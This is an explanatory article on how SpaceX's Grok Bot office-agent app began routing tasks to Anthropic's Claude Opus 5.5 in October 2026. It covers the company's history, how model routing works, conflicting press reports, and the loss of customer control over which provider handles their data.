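# Grok Bot's use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5

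## Grok Bot and the companies behind it

Grok Bot is an app whose software agents carry out office and personal tasks on a computer in the cloud. It comes from SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. On 7 October 2026, Musk said that the app would use the best available AI model for each task, including Claude Opus 5.5 from the rival company Anthropic.

The announcement surprised people because SpaceXAI trains its own large models, called Grok. Musk started the business in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, noted that he has spent heavily on computing to train the models. They are frontier models, meaning they are near the limit of what anyone can currently build, and a company that spends so much on its models would normally want to use them in its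 products. Miranda (2026), in *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA*, reported the news to Spanish readers as Musk giving in.

Anthropic was also an awkward choice of supplier. Only two months earlier, SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool, as a key part of Musk's effort to gain ground on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). But the purchase also makes the October news less surprising, because Grok Bot runs on Cursor's systems, and Cursor was already buying models from Anthropic and several other companies before SpaceX owned it.

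### What Grok Bot does

SpaceXAI released a public beta of Grok Bot on 11 August 2026. At first, only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium could use it, and larger businesses had to join a waiting list, according to The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*. By November, most of the company's paid plans included it.

A chatbot answers questions in a conversation, while an agent can also open websites, edit files and fill in forms, working through many steps with little supervision. The launch documentation, SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot*, defines a Bot as "a single persistent, named agent". (SpaceXAI changed its name to SpaceXSI in October 2026, and its documentation now carries the new name.) Users can create several Bots, give each a name and a job, and message them as they would a colleague. The Grok chat app is a separate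 product with its own usage limits.

Each user gets one cloud computer with a web browser, a file system and a command line. Files and sign-ins stay in place from one task to the next. The company's *Frequently asked questions* say that all of a user's Bots share this computer and that each has only its own screen, though press reports have sometimes said that every Bot has its own machine. Sharing makes it easy for one Bot to pick up where another stopped, but a user who signs in to a payroll site for one Bot has signed in all of them. SpaceXAI warns customers not to rely on separate Bots as a security boundary. Users are separated from each other much more firmly than Bots are, because each user's computer is a small virtual machine with its own memory and operating-system kernel, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, and no user can reach another's.

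The desktop and phone apps do little more than show the conversation and collect the user's approvals. The work happens in the cloud, so it continues when the user closes their laptop.

Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* includes a ready-made prompt for weekly expenses. An office worker creates a Bot called Expense Manager and connects it to the firm's expense system, the finance inbox and some spreadsheets. In the first message, the worker attaches the expenses policy and asks for this week's summary. The Bot is to match receipts from the inbox, flag anything that breaks the policy and draft one follow-up for each person responsible, but it must not send the messages or change any reimbursement.

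The app passes this message to Cursor's servers, which choose a model and send it the request. The model outputs a first action, perhaps a search of the inbox. If the service has a connector (a structured link between Grok Bot and an outside app), the servers use it to carry out the search. Otherwise, the Bot uses the browser on the cloud computer, much as a person would. The result goes back to the model, which produces the next action, and this repeats until the summary is ready.

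A Bot can fill in a password that the user has saved, without the model seeing it. If it cannot get past a single sign-on page or a CAPTCHA, it hands the computer over to the user. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* advises the user to complete only the blocked step and then tell the Bot to continue.

The worker comes back to a summary and a set of email drafts. Auto Review, a separate model, checks a Bot's actions before they run. If the worker tells the Bot to send the emails, Auto Review either lets them go or puts an approval card in the chat showing what the Bot is about to do. The worker can usually allow the action once, allow it always, or deny it, according to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. An approval does not undo anything the Bot has already done.

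If the result is good, the worker can save the method as a "skill" and schedule it as a "routine" that runs every week. The Bot can also work in a team with other Bots. In one example in SpaceXSI's *Use Cases*, three Bots divide the work on the month-end accounts: one matches invoices to purchase orders, another reconciles expenses with receipts, and the third lists every mismatch for a person to sign off.

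Even this small job involves many calls to a model, some to read receipts, some to apply a policy and some to write polite emails. The design doesn't require the same model to handle all of them.

### How xAI became SpaceXAI

Musk founded the business as xAI, a company separate from SpaceX. He started it partly because he disliked OpenAI, which he had helped to found, according to Condon and O'Brien (2026) in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*. xAI built the Grok chatbot and later bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter.

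SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI. Musk publicly justified the merger by predicting that data centres in space, which SpaceX's rockets could launch, would become the cheapest way to run AI within two or three years. Other companies building data centres, including Microsoft, did not share that forecast. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites people familiar with the deal who put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion.

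On 6 May Musk wrote that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and would "just be SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX" (China Daily, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). The same day, the business announced that Anthropic would use one of its supercomputers. SpaceX listed its shares in June, and Gizmodo (2026) reported the formal change of name on 6 July. Three months later, in the week of the Grok Bot announcement, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Articles from 2026 therefore call the business xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI, and sometimes just SpaceX.

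### How SpaceX bought Cursor

Cursor is an assistant that helps programmers write and debug code. Anysphere, a San Francisco startup, launched it in 2023 and grew very quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Anysphere was in talks to raise $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation.

SpaceX formed a partnership with Cursor that month. Cursor would contribute its knowledge of AI coding and SpaceX its Colossus supercomputer, and SpaceX would have the option to buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion. Accounts of the deal's $10 billion figure differ slightly. Fortune described a $10 billion collaboration that included the right to buy Cursor, whereas WTOP (2026) described the $10 billion as what SpaceX could pay to work with Cursor instead of buying it.

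SpaceX took up the option on 16 June, days after its shares began trading. It signed a merger agreement that valued Cursor at $60 billion and kept it as a wholly owned subsidiary, according to the regulatory filing quoted in Open Magazine's *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor Maker Anysphere in $60 Billion AI Bet* (2026). SpaceX paid in shares. Cursor's customers were one attraction, since SpaceXAI had sold little to businesses until then. Another was joint work on models. SpaceX said in June that the two companies had been training one together for months (The National, 2026), and in July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor.

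The purchase took effect on 14 August. Cursor told its customers that SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. It did not present the deal as a reason to stop offering other companies' models.

The name "Grok Build" has referred to two products, neither of which is Grok Bot. In May 2026 it was the name of SpaceXAI's own coding agent. *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent for developers* (Çelebi, 2026) described the agent as a competitor to Anthropic's Claude Code, open only to subscribers paying $300 a month. Grok Build and Cursor were still separate products in August, when Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* listed both as places to use the new Grok model. By early December, according to a DevOps.com report that month, SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The name refers to SpaceXAI's tool in articles from the summer and probably to Cursor in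 articles from December.

### Grok Bot's place inside Cursor

Grok Bot came out three days before the purchase closed, but it was already a Cursor product in most practical respects. The Next Web had reported in July that Cursor was developing a general office agent codenamed Sand. Grok Bot is likely the finished version of Sand, although The Next Web did not make that connection. Cursor's administrator instructions still reserve variable names that begin with "SAND_" on the Bots' computers.

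The accounts are Cursor's too. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* noted at launch that the app used Cursor's sign-on and privacy settings. To delete a Grok Bot account, a customer has to delete the whole Cursor account. Cursor's servers also receive each request and select the model. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security* bears more directly on the use of Claude. It says that the rules on how long outside model companies may keep customers' data follow "Cursor's existing provider agreements", which suggests that Grok Bot took over supply arrangements Cursor had already made.

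Cursor's entry in Slack's app directory names models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google as well as Cursor's own. On 28 August OpenAI said it would stop providing models to Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, would keep to its terms. It proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that hours after the announcement, Anthropic said it planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

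Cursor, then, was routinely sending customers' requests to Claude well before October, but it was new for an app with Grok in its name to do the same.

### Claude, and how one company uses another's model

Anthropic is an American AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Claude is the name of its chatbot and of the models behind it, which come in several families that differ in ability and price. Opus was the top family until mid-2026. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* reported in July that Opus had recently lost that place, and Claude Fable now ranks above it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 at a lower price than its predecessor. Musk therefore named a new and capable model, but not one from Anthropic's top family.

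Cursor uses Claude through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model and receive its output. Claude runs on computers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so Cursor does not need its own copy. A customer using Cursor's product may never see Anthropic's name.

The price depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. A token is a small unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, and suppliers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. In July, according to Axios, Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output, while Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Opus model, cost $5 and $25. At those rates, a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would cost 2.6 cents on Grok and 7.5 cents on Opus. The difference is trivial for a single request,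 but an agent that works through an inbox may make hundreds of them.

Model routing is the industry's term for using software to decide which model handles each request. Grok Bot's router chooses between first-party models, which SpaceXAI makes, and third-party models, which SpaceXAI buys from other companies. A simple router might send all coding to one model and all images to another, while a more elaborate one might weigh the difficulty of each request against the cost.

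A request from Grok Bot can contain the text of a customer's emails or accounts, so when it goes to Claude, an outside company handles that customer's data. Data protection contracts call such a company a sub-processor, which SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* defines as "any third-party processor engaged by SpaceXSI to process Personal Data" in providing its services. Grok Bot may use a third-party model only if the provider is on the published list of sub-processors.

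## What Musk announced in October 2026 and how it was reported

Musk announced the change in a short post on X. As Constantin quoted him, he wrote that "going forward" SpaceX "will use the best back end model for any given task", and he named Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney (which generates images), Suno (which generates music) and "other leading APIs". A back end model runs behind the app, out of the user's sight. The only criterion he gave for choosing among them was "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome".

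Reports gave different dates for Musk's post. 송 (2026), in *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명*, an article on the South Korean news site Wikitree, noted that Tesla North timed it at 11:46 p.m. on 6 October, while another site, tbreak, dated it to 7 October. Both dates are correct, depending on the time zone. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and the number for this post corresponds to 06:46 UTC on 7 October, which was 11:46 p.m. on 6 October in California.

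The post had 35.9 million views by Tesla North's count, while Grok Bot had 418,000 weekly users in mid-September, according to a Bloomberg figure that 송 repeats. Most people who read about the change had probably never used the product.

Musk also said that simple questions will go to small, fast models and questions with complex answers will go to large ones, according to the Spanish translation Miranda printed. Small models cost less to run and reply sooner, but they make more mistakes on hard problems. Musk named no company in this statement, so a simple question could go to a small Grok model or to another company's.

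An employee on the Grok Bot team who posts as Lauren wrote "Grok Bot is getting an upgrade!" about eighteen minutes after Musk's announcement, judging by the posts' identification numbers. According to 송, Lauren added the same day that every Bot runs on Opus 5.5 and can start cloud agents on any of the models in Cursor. A cloud agent here is an additional agent that the Bot assigns a separate task. 송 concluded that Claude had become the main engine of every Bot, rather than a model Grok Bot used only for occasional tasks.

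### Where the statements conflict

Under Musk's rule about difficulty, a small, fast model should answer when a user asks a Bot something simple, such as what day of the week the 14th falls on. If every Bot runs on Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's most capable models answers instead. Lauren's statement is also hard to reconcile with Musk's promise to pick the best model for each task, unless Opus 5.5 is the best at everything except pictures and music.

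Within each Bot, Opus 5.5 might read the user's message, plan the job and hand parts of it to other models. Midjourney would then draw the picture, and a cloud agent on another Cursor model would write the code. Lauren's remark about cloud agents fits this arrangement well. "Task" in Musk's post would mean part of a job rather than the user's whole request. But the trivial question about the calendar would still go to Opus 5.5, so this arrangement doesn't explain the rule about small models.

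Lauren may also have been describing Grok Bot as it stood that day, while Musk was describing what he wanted it to become. Lauren used the present tense and Musk wrote "will", which supports this reading. But *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's audit of the coverage, reports that an undated Cursor help article describes the routing as how Grok Bot works, so the routing may not have been only a plan.

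Lauren, who works on the product and made a specific claim about it, is probably the better guide to what was running on 7 October, while Musk is the better authority on what SpaceX intended. Neither mentioned Grok 4.7, which makes their statements harder to interpret. According to the tbreak report that 송 cites, SpaceXAI had released that model in September after training it to work with Grok Bot's harness, the software that runs the Bots. A model trained for the app would be an obvious candidate for at least some of the app's work, but Lauren's statement, taken literally, leaves Grok 4.7 only the cloud agents.

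### What the announcement left out

Musk did not say which tasks would go to which model, as Constantin and tbreak both pointed out. Suno would probably handle music, since SpaceXAI has no music model of its own. Midjourney's role is less clear, because Grok already has an image generator, Imagine, and Musk did not say how Grok Bot would choose between the two.

Musk gave no starting date or price. SpaceXAI sells Grok Bot only as part of other subscriptions, so customers would want to know whether a Bot running on a more expensive model uses up their plan's allowance faster. SpaceX has not disclosed what it pays Anthropic, or whether it gets Opus 5.5 under Cursor's existing agreement or a new one.

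Some people replying to Musk asked what happens to their personal information when a conversation passes to a company such as Anthropic, and how they could opt out. Musk did not explain, according to Tesla North. The worry was common that week. Constantin cites a Business Insider report, published the day before, on early users who had deleted AI agents over privacy. One man in that report still used Grok Bot but had not connected it to his email.

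Anthropic appears to have made no public statement about Grok Bot's use of Claude. *Grok Bot just got a lot smarter thanks to Anthropic's Claude* (Hall, 2026) links to an Anthropic announcement, but that announcement is about the computing power Anthropic buys from SpaceX. All public information about the October change therefore comes from the company buying access to Claude. A statement from Anthropic could at least have settled whether the supply agreement was new.

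### How "will" became "now"

Several reports presented Musk's "will use" as something that had already happened. Eight hours after the post, Hall wrote that Grok Bot "now uses" Opus 5.5 and that it could do so "as of today". Constantin kept the future tense in the article, but its online summary has Musk saying that Grok Bot "will now use" the outside models. The headline of InternetUA's *Маск прокачав Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that the bot has gained access to Midjourney, Claude and Suno, but the text says that it will choose among models in future.

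The Stochastic Parrot, a site that uses AI models to check news stories against their sources, made this shift the main theme of its audit. It rated 7 of 13 headlines as supported, 5 as stretched and 1 as unsupported. Its judge was Claude Opus 5, which is awkward in a story about Anthropic. The ratings are matters of judgement and deserve some caution, but anyone can check the point about "will" and "now" by reading Musk's post.

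The reports that used "now" may still have been right about Claude, because "going forward" can mean "from today" and Lauren's statement was in the present tense. But three of the reports are not independent confirmation of the 7 October date, because 송 took it from tbreak, and tbreak took it from 9to5Mac, which published Hall's article. The evidence Hall gave was Lauren's line about an upgrade, which contains no date.

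The Stochastic Parrot also searched Grok Bot's public changelog and found no mention of Claude, Opus or Anthropic in its newest entry, for version 0.68.1. This is only weak evidence against an October start, because Cursor's servers choose the model and the company can switch models without releasing a new version of the app.

Grok Bot was probably using Opus 5.5 by 7 October and may have started earlier. Lauren's statement does not cover Midjourney or Suno, and Musk's promise is the only support for the Ukrainian headline's claim that the bot already had access to both. A week later, Rakt (2026) still wrote in *Grok Bot : la plateforme IA de SpaceX est devenue ultra-intéressante* that the app "will be able to" use the outside models.

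### The origin of "reasoning and coding"

Some readers believed that SpaceX had chosen Claude specifically for reasoning and coding. The Stochastic Parrot traced the claim to Android Headlines, a technology news site, which said Claude handled "heavy reasoning and coding". None of the documents that the audit retrieved gives Claude that role. Musk's announcement lists Claude without giving it a role, and his rule about difficulty does not mention Claude.

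Miranda openly guessed at the same two tasks in the 7 October article, writing that the agent *could*, for example, rely on Claude for reasoning and programming. Android Headlines may have repeated a guess like this without the "could", or its writer may have had the same idea independently, which is plausible because Claude is well known as a coding model.

The guess is sensible, but there are reasons to doubt it. InternetUA describes Grok 4.7 as a model for programming and for complex jobs that can last several hours, so SpaceXAI had its own candidate for this work. Lauren's statement instead suggests that the guess is too narrow, because if every Bot runs on Opus 5.5, Claude also reads the receipts and drafts the polite emails.

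### Confusion about the product

Some reports made a more basic mistake and confused Grok Bot with Grok. Miranda's headline says Musk is using his rivals' AI "en Grok", and the article calls the product X's assistant, which describes the Grok chat app. InternetUA's headline also describes Musk as boosting "Grok". Musk's wording may have contributed to the confusion, since the subject of his sentence was SpaceX as a whole. But in Miranda's translation, the announcement begins by calling itself an important note about Grok Bot. Nothing in it suggests that Claude will answer questions typed into the Grok chat app.

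Grok Bot is a general office agent whose uses include expenses, slide decks, code and customer support, so descriptions of it as a customer-service system are also wrong. The mistake probably began because businesses can use it to handle support tickets, at prices starting from $0.20 a ticket according to Tesla North.

### How commentators read the news

Miranda supported the view that the announcement was a climbdown by pointing out that Musk had called Claude misanthropic and evil only months before. City AM, a London business newspaper, similarly described Musk as turning to a rival for help. Hall wrote that Claude was replacing "less capable models" made by SpaceXAI and Cursor.

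Daily Beirut, according to 송's summary, reported that Grok Bot had become a router for other companies' models and that SpaceX might be putting less weight on building the best model and more on supplying infrastructure to other AI companies. Rakt focused on the benefit to users and found the app far more attractive once it no longer depended on Grok models. The tbreak report noted that SpaceX, which already supplied Anthropic with computing power, would now be its customer too.

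## How Grok Bot chooses a model and what customers can see

Customers cannot choose Grok Bot's model, and the app doesn't show which model answered. According to SpaceXSI's FAQ, updated on 12 November 2026, Grok Bot uses "the backend model most likely to deliver the best outcome" for each task. Musk used similar wording on X. The model may be one of SpaceXAI's own or come from an outside provider, and it can change between requests.

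In the same answer, the company explains what happens to the price when it routes a task to Opus 5.5, which confirms that Claude is one of the models and implies that some tasks go to other models. If so, Grok Bot employee Lauren's statement that every Bot runs on Opus 5.5 was either loosely worded or out of date by November.

### The path of a request

When the office worker from the earlier example asks Expense Manager for the weekly summary, Cursor's servers choose a model and, according to the security page SpaceXSI updated on 23 November, apply the firm's rules for its Bots. They send the model a prompt containing the worker's message and any material the Bot has gathered so far.

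Firms on the Enterprise plan can add a check before the model runs. With "inference hooks", a beta feature, Cursor sends the request to a security server that the firm runs or gets from a vendor, which allows or blocks the request. A bank could use it to stop prompts that contain account numbers.

Cursor's servers carry out the model's actions in connected apps such as Gmail, using an access token that they never send to the model. They label outside content, such as web pages, as untrusted because an attacker can hide instructions to the Bot in a page's text.

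The worker sees one continuous conversation even if different models read the receipts and write the emails. The finished summary doesn't name a model, and the firm's spending page lists the work only as Grok Bot usage. Workers get the same service whether they want only Claude or want to avoid Anthropic.

### How routing works

SpaceX has not published its method for choosing between models, but other companies have described theirs, and the general idea is simple. For each model, a router estimates the chance that it will do the task well and what it will cost. It then picks the model with the highest value of

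p × V − c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth in money, and c is the cost of running the model.

Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per task, a large one costs 6 cents, and a good result is worth $1. With invented success rates for two tasks, the values in cents are:

| Task | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Say what day the 14th falls on | 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98 | 0.995 × 100 − 6 = 93.5 |
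| Decide whether a receipt breaks the policy | 0.70 × 100 − 1 = 69 | 0.90 × 100 − 6 = 84 |

The router sends the calendar question to the small model and the receipt to the large one. But if a correct decision on the receipt is worth only 20 cents, the small model scores 13 and the large one 12, so the small model gets both tasks. The choice depends on how much the company values a good answer and how good the models are.

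Musk's criterion, the best outcome, does not include cost. A router that followed it literally would send even the calendar question to the large model, because 99.5% is more than 99%. Musk also says that simple questions go to small, fast models, which makes sense only if the router also considers cost or speed. SpaceX has not said how much weight it gives to either.

A real router has to learn the success rates from experience. Microsoft sells developers a router that it trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. The router weighs quality, cost and latency (the delay before a reply).

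Cursor has published a more detailed account of its own system, Cursor Router, which chooses models for programmers in the Cursor coding tool. It is a separate product from Grok Bot, and SpaceX has not said whether the two share any methods. *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* (O'Keefe and Volkov) explains that Cursor collected hundreds of thousands of turns from real coding sessions. Cursor counted an answer as a success if the programmer then moved on to another task, and as a failure if the programmer corrected the agent.

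Cursor used this data to train a predictor called Compass, which scores each new turn from 0 to 1 for how likely the user is to be satisfied with the answer. Cursor treats a high score as a sign that the turn is simple. Turns above a threshold go to Grok because it is cheap. For turns below it, the router looks up which models have done best on that kind of work. A more expensive model is eligible only if there is roughly a 75% chance that it is better than the cheap one, and the router keeps the average cost per turn within a budget.

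Turns that Compass rated most likely to succeed did so 96% of the time, and those it rated least likely succeeded 71% of the time. The score is informative, but many turns that look difficult don't end in a correction. Cursor tuned the system on past data, then tested it on live traffic. The setting aimed at quality satisfied users slightly more than Claude Fable did, at 68% lower cost. A cheaper setting did better than Claude Opus 4.8 at 41% lower cost.

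Cursor ran these tests itself on a product it sells. A programmer who moves on may not have noticed the mistake, and this weakness in the tests would matter for Grok Bot. Code often fails soon after someone runs it, but an expense that a Bot wrongly approved might go unnoticed until an audit.

O'Keefe and Volkov also found that no model was best at everything. Grok offered good value on routine work, Opus was strong on database queries and on making code run faster, and Fable was best at debugging. OpenAI's Sol did well at planning, but Cursor has probably lost access to it since. IDC (2026), a market research firm, reported in September that OpenAI's withdrawal on 12 November would remove its models from the selection that Cursor manages. If Grok Bot draws on the same suppliers, it now has fewer alternatives to Claude.

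Savings from routing can come with a larger loss of quality. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, tested its own router against sending every request to Claude Opus 5. The router could choose among three Claude models of different sizes. On 220 prompts from six public benchmarks, the router passed 91.8%, compared with 94.5% for Opus alone, and cost 40.4% less. On a set of 8,399 queries, it cost 74.5% less but kept only 87.3% of the quality. The gap between the two results suggests that a single savings figure means little unless the mix of tasks is known.

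A router can save money on a long job by keeping the same model throughout. Suppliers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so switching partway through means paying full price for the new model to process everything again. O'Keefe and Volkov include this in their cost figures. The automatic mode of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot times its switches to avoid the expense, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026). An agent such as Expense Manager sends the model a growing record of its work at every step. Even a router built to choose the best model for each task might therefore leave most of a Bot's work with Opus 5.5, which would make Musk's and Lauren's statements easier to reconcile.

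### Who writes the code

A Bot can write a short script on its own cloud computer, using whichever model the router selects. For larger jobs, it can hand the work to one of Cursor's Cloud Agents, which run on separate computers. The widely repeated claim that Grok Bot uses Claude for coding leaves out these details.

In a Cursor forum thread from late August or early September, *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, a staff member explained that these agents run in the user's own Cursor account. They use the user's default model for Cloud Agents unless Grok Bot specifies another. The user can also tell Grok Bot which model to use, and it will pass the instruction on.

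Under this rule, the claim that coding goes to Claude is true only for some users. Users who prefer Claude get code from it, but a user whose default is Grok 4.7 gets code from Grok, even if the Bot that requested the work runs on Opus 5.5. The Bot might also specify Claude when it starts the agent, but neither Cursor nor SpaceX has said how often that happens.

The rule probably still holds. On 7 October, Lauren said Bots could start cloud agents on any model in Cursor, which fits the rule well. A late-November copy of xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* says that delegated coding runs under the customer's existing Cloud Agent controls and that delegation is on by default. It doesn't mention a default model, so the most specific evidence is still a forum answer about three months old.

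The setting doesn't always work, either. In a bug report titled *Cloud Agent ignores selected model (Grok 4.5) and switched to Opus 4.8*, a Cursor user who had chosen Grok as the default found a Cloud Agent running on Claude instead. The user got no notice of the switch and saw higher token use than expected. This is only one report, and the user had not started the agent from Grok Bot, but it shows that a customer's settings don't prove which model ran.

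Users therefore have more say over the model that writes their code than over the one that reads their email.

### What changed between September and November

Customers could once see more. Cursor first published documentation for Grok Bot on 1 September and added a security page on 3 September, according to a log of changes in Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs*. Cursor's early guide for teams dates from the first week of September, because it still told Enterprise customers to contact their account team to turn on Grok Bot, advice that Cursor replaced on 8 September. By November, Cursor had reversed its position on two important points and added two protections.

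| | Earlier documents | November documents |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answered | Usage analytics name it | Usage views do not name it |
| Team's list of allowed models | Grok Bot follows it by default, without a guarantee | The list does not apply to Grok Bot |
| Firm's own checks on prompts | Not available | Inference hooks, in beta for Enterprise |
| US-only data programme | Does not cover Grok Bot by default | Covers Grok Bot for customers who enrol |

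The earlier analytics also covered failovers, in which a backup model takes over because the first is unavailable. An administrator could have checked whether Claude had handled a particular request.

The wording probably changed around the end of October, about three weeks after Musk's announcement. A copy of the security page from 25 October, published by SpaceXSI, has the old text, and a copy of Cursor's *Grok Bot security FAQ* from 2 November has the new text. The clearest change is in the answer about whether a customer can restrict the models. The October copy of xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* warned that enforcement of the team's list was "not guaranteed", but by 12 November xAI's answer began with "No".

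The list of allowed models was never a dependable control. Even in September, administrators had to acknowledge that Grok Bot might not follow it. A control that usually works is still useful if customers can check the analytics for exceptions, but they lost the list and the analytics at the same time.

SpaceX has not explained the change, but Musk's promise suggests a reason. If a firm's list left out Anthropic's models, Grok Bot could not have used Opus 5.5 for that firm even when it was the best choice. Billing may be another reason. The earlier documents said charges depended on which model answered, so customers needed to see the model's name to understand their bills. The November FAQ says using Opus 5.5 does not change the price per token.

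A company can route requests automatically and still show customers which model it used and follow their restrictions. Cursor says that Cursor Router follows an Enterprise team's model controls and uses an allowed model if the team has blocked the router's first choice. Administrators can have it show the model's name at the start of each response, though Cursor recommends hiding the name so that people judge only the result. GitHub shows the name when a Copilot user hovers over a response, and Copilot's automatic mode also follows the administrator's policies.

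### Firms that limit who handles their data

Suppose an accounting firm has promised its clients that only certain companies will handle their records, and it has approved Cursor and SpaceXAI but not Anthropic. In September, the firm could have left Claude off its list of allowed models and checked the analytics to see whether Grok Bot had used only the models on the list. It now has to assume that any model provider on the sub-processor list may receive its clients' data.

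The company advises customers whose contracts restrict sub-processors to contact their account team, and it has not published a standard way to exclude one provider. Inference hooks can't do this, because they check what a prompt contains and can only allow or block it. The US-only programme keeps processing in the US but doesn't let the customer choose which company does it. Unless the firm can negotiate an exception, it must approve every model provider on the list or keep its clients' records out of Grok Bot.

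Administrators on the Enterprise plan can also turn Grok Bot off. On the smaller Teams plan, every member has it by default and there is no off switch. The only exceptions are teams on certain older billing plans or on an older setting called Privacy Mode (Legacy), which does not allow the data storage that Grok Bot needs.

The current Privacy Mode allows the customer's data to be stored but prevents anyone from using it for training. In August, a Cursor forum user, yu-iskw, asked in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account* whether the mode covered Grok Bot. A staff member replied that it did, and that it applied to Cursor and to every model provider, including xAI. A team's setting overrides its members' settings.

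Privacy Mode also includes zero data retention, so model providers do not keep prompts or outputs after processing them. This protects customers against later leaks and misuse, but the provider still has to read the data to produce an answer. The accounting firm's promise is about who may handle the records, so the firm would break it even if Anthropic deleted everything immediately.

Even under zero data retention, providers may run classifiers that look for abuse and safety risks, and may store flagged data for investigation. Innocent work can trigger these classifiers, such as when a security consultant asks a Bot to summarise a break-in report that includes the attacker's code. If the provider kept the text, the consultant could not tell from Grok Bot which company had it. SpaceXSI's security page doesn't say how long a provider may keep flagged data or whether the customer will be told.

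The rule covers only the model providers, so a firm's documents can stay on Cursor's cloud computers for as long as the firm uses the service.

Data retention may have influenced which Claude model Musk named. Tech Dev Notes records that Cursor listed Opus 5.5 as compatible with zero data retention on 22 September, the day Anthropic released it. According to Cursor's documentation, customers on Privacy Mode or the Enterprise plan need an administrator's approval to use Claude Fable 5.1, which is from the family above Opus. Grok Bot has no model settings where an administrator could give that approval, so Opus would have been much easier to use for every customer. SpaceX has not given this as its reason.

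### Outside models before October

Grok Bot may have been using other companies' models before Musk's announcement. A week after the launch, Vo (2026) complained in *My Hands-On Review of GrokBot, Cursor Origin, and the Grok 4.6 Model* that Grok Bot's personality had "Claude Slop", meaning a bland style she associates with Claude. Vo tests many models, and she also thought Grok 4.6's designs looked refreshingly unlike Claude's.

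But she was judging by the app's tone and could not see which model was running. An app's instructions affect how its model writes, and a model trained on Claude's outputs could also sound like Claude. The article is also careless in places. It called SpaceX's purchase of Cursor "entirely fictional" four days after the deal closed.

The documents are better evidence, although they show only what was possible. The staff member who answered yu-iskw in August referred to "any model provider (including xAI)", which suggests there was more than one. In early September, Cursor told customers that the mix of models could change and that it guaranteed "no fixed vendor set". Grok Bot seems to rely on Cursor's existing supply agreements, so it could have used an outside model without a new one. Opus 5.5 had been available in Cursor for two weeks when Musk mentioned it.

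Hall, however, reported for 9to5Mac that Claude was replacing models made by SpaceXAI and Cursor, which implies that Grok Bot had mostly used the company's own models until then. Both could be true if outside models served mainly as backups. A team administrator who saved the usage analytics from September could settle the question, because the analytics then listed the model used for each request.

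## The view that SpaceX conceded Claude is the better model

Several reports took the October announcement as Musk's admission that Claude was better than Grok. Qué!'s *Elon Musk dobla el brazo y Grok Claude entra en Grok Bot* (2026), like Miranda, described it as Musk giving in.

This reading is persuasive mainly because SpaceXAI could have used Grok 4.7, a cheaper model it had released just over two weeks before the announcement. Choosing Claude meant paying a rival and taking some ridicule, so SpaceX presumably expected noticeably better results from it.

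### What Musk has said about Claude

In 2025 Musk dismissed Anthropic, writing that "Winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", according to The News International's *Elon Musk changes tune on Anthropic, calls it ‘leader in AI’* (2026). In early July 2026 he wrote on X that he had been "clearly wrong" about the company, that it was "obviously currently the leader in AI" and that "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable". (Mythos is a Claude model that Anthropic first gave only to selected organisations, and Fable is its counterpart for general use.) Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, took this as an admission of defeat, at least for now.

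But the July statement was about Anthropic's best models, and Opus was no longer among them. That week, Musk called his new Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", and SpaceXAI published a chart showing Grok 4.5 beating Opus 4.8 on several tests, as Axios reported. Musk was conceding that Fable was ahead, but he claimed to have caught up with Opus.

By September, Musk was comparing Grok with a newer Opus. According to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), he said on 14 September, a week before Grok 4.7 came out, that the model was roughly as capable as Opus 5 and that SpaceXAI still had to fix how it handled images and other media. Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day after Grok 4.7's release. If Musk's comparison was right, his newest model was about as capable as Anthropic's previous Opus when he made the October announcement.

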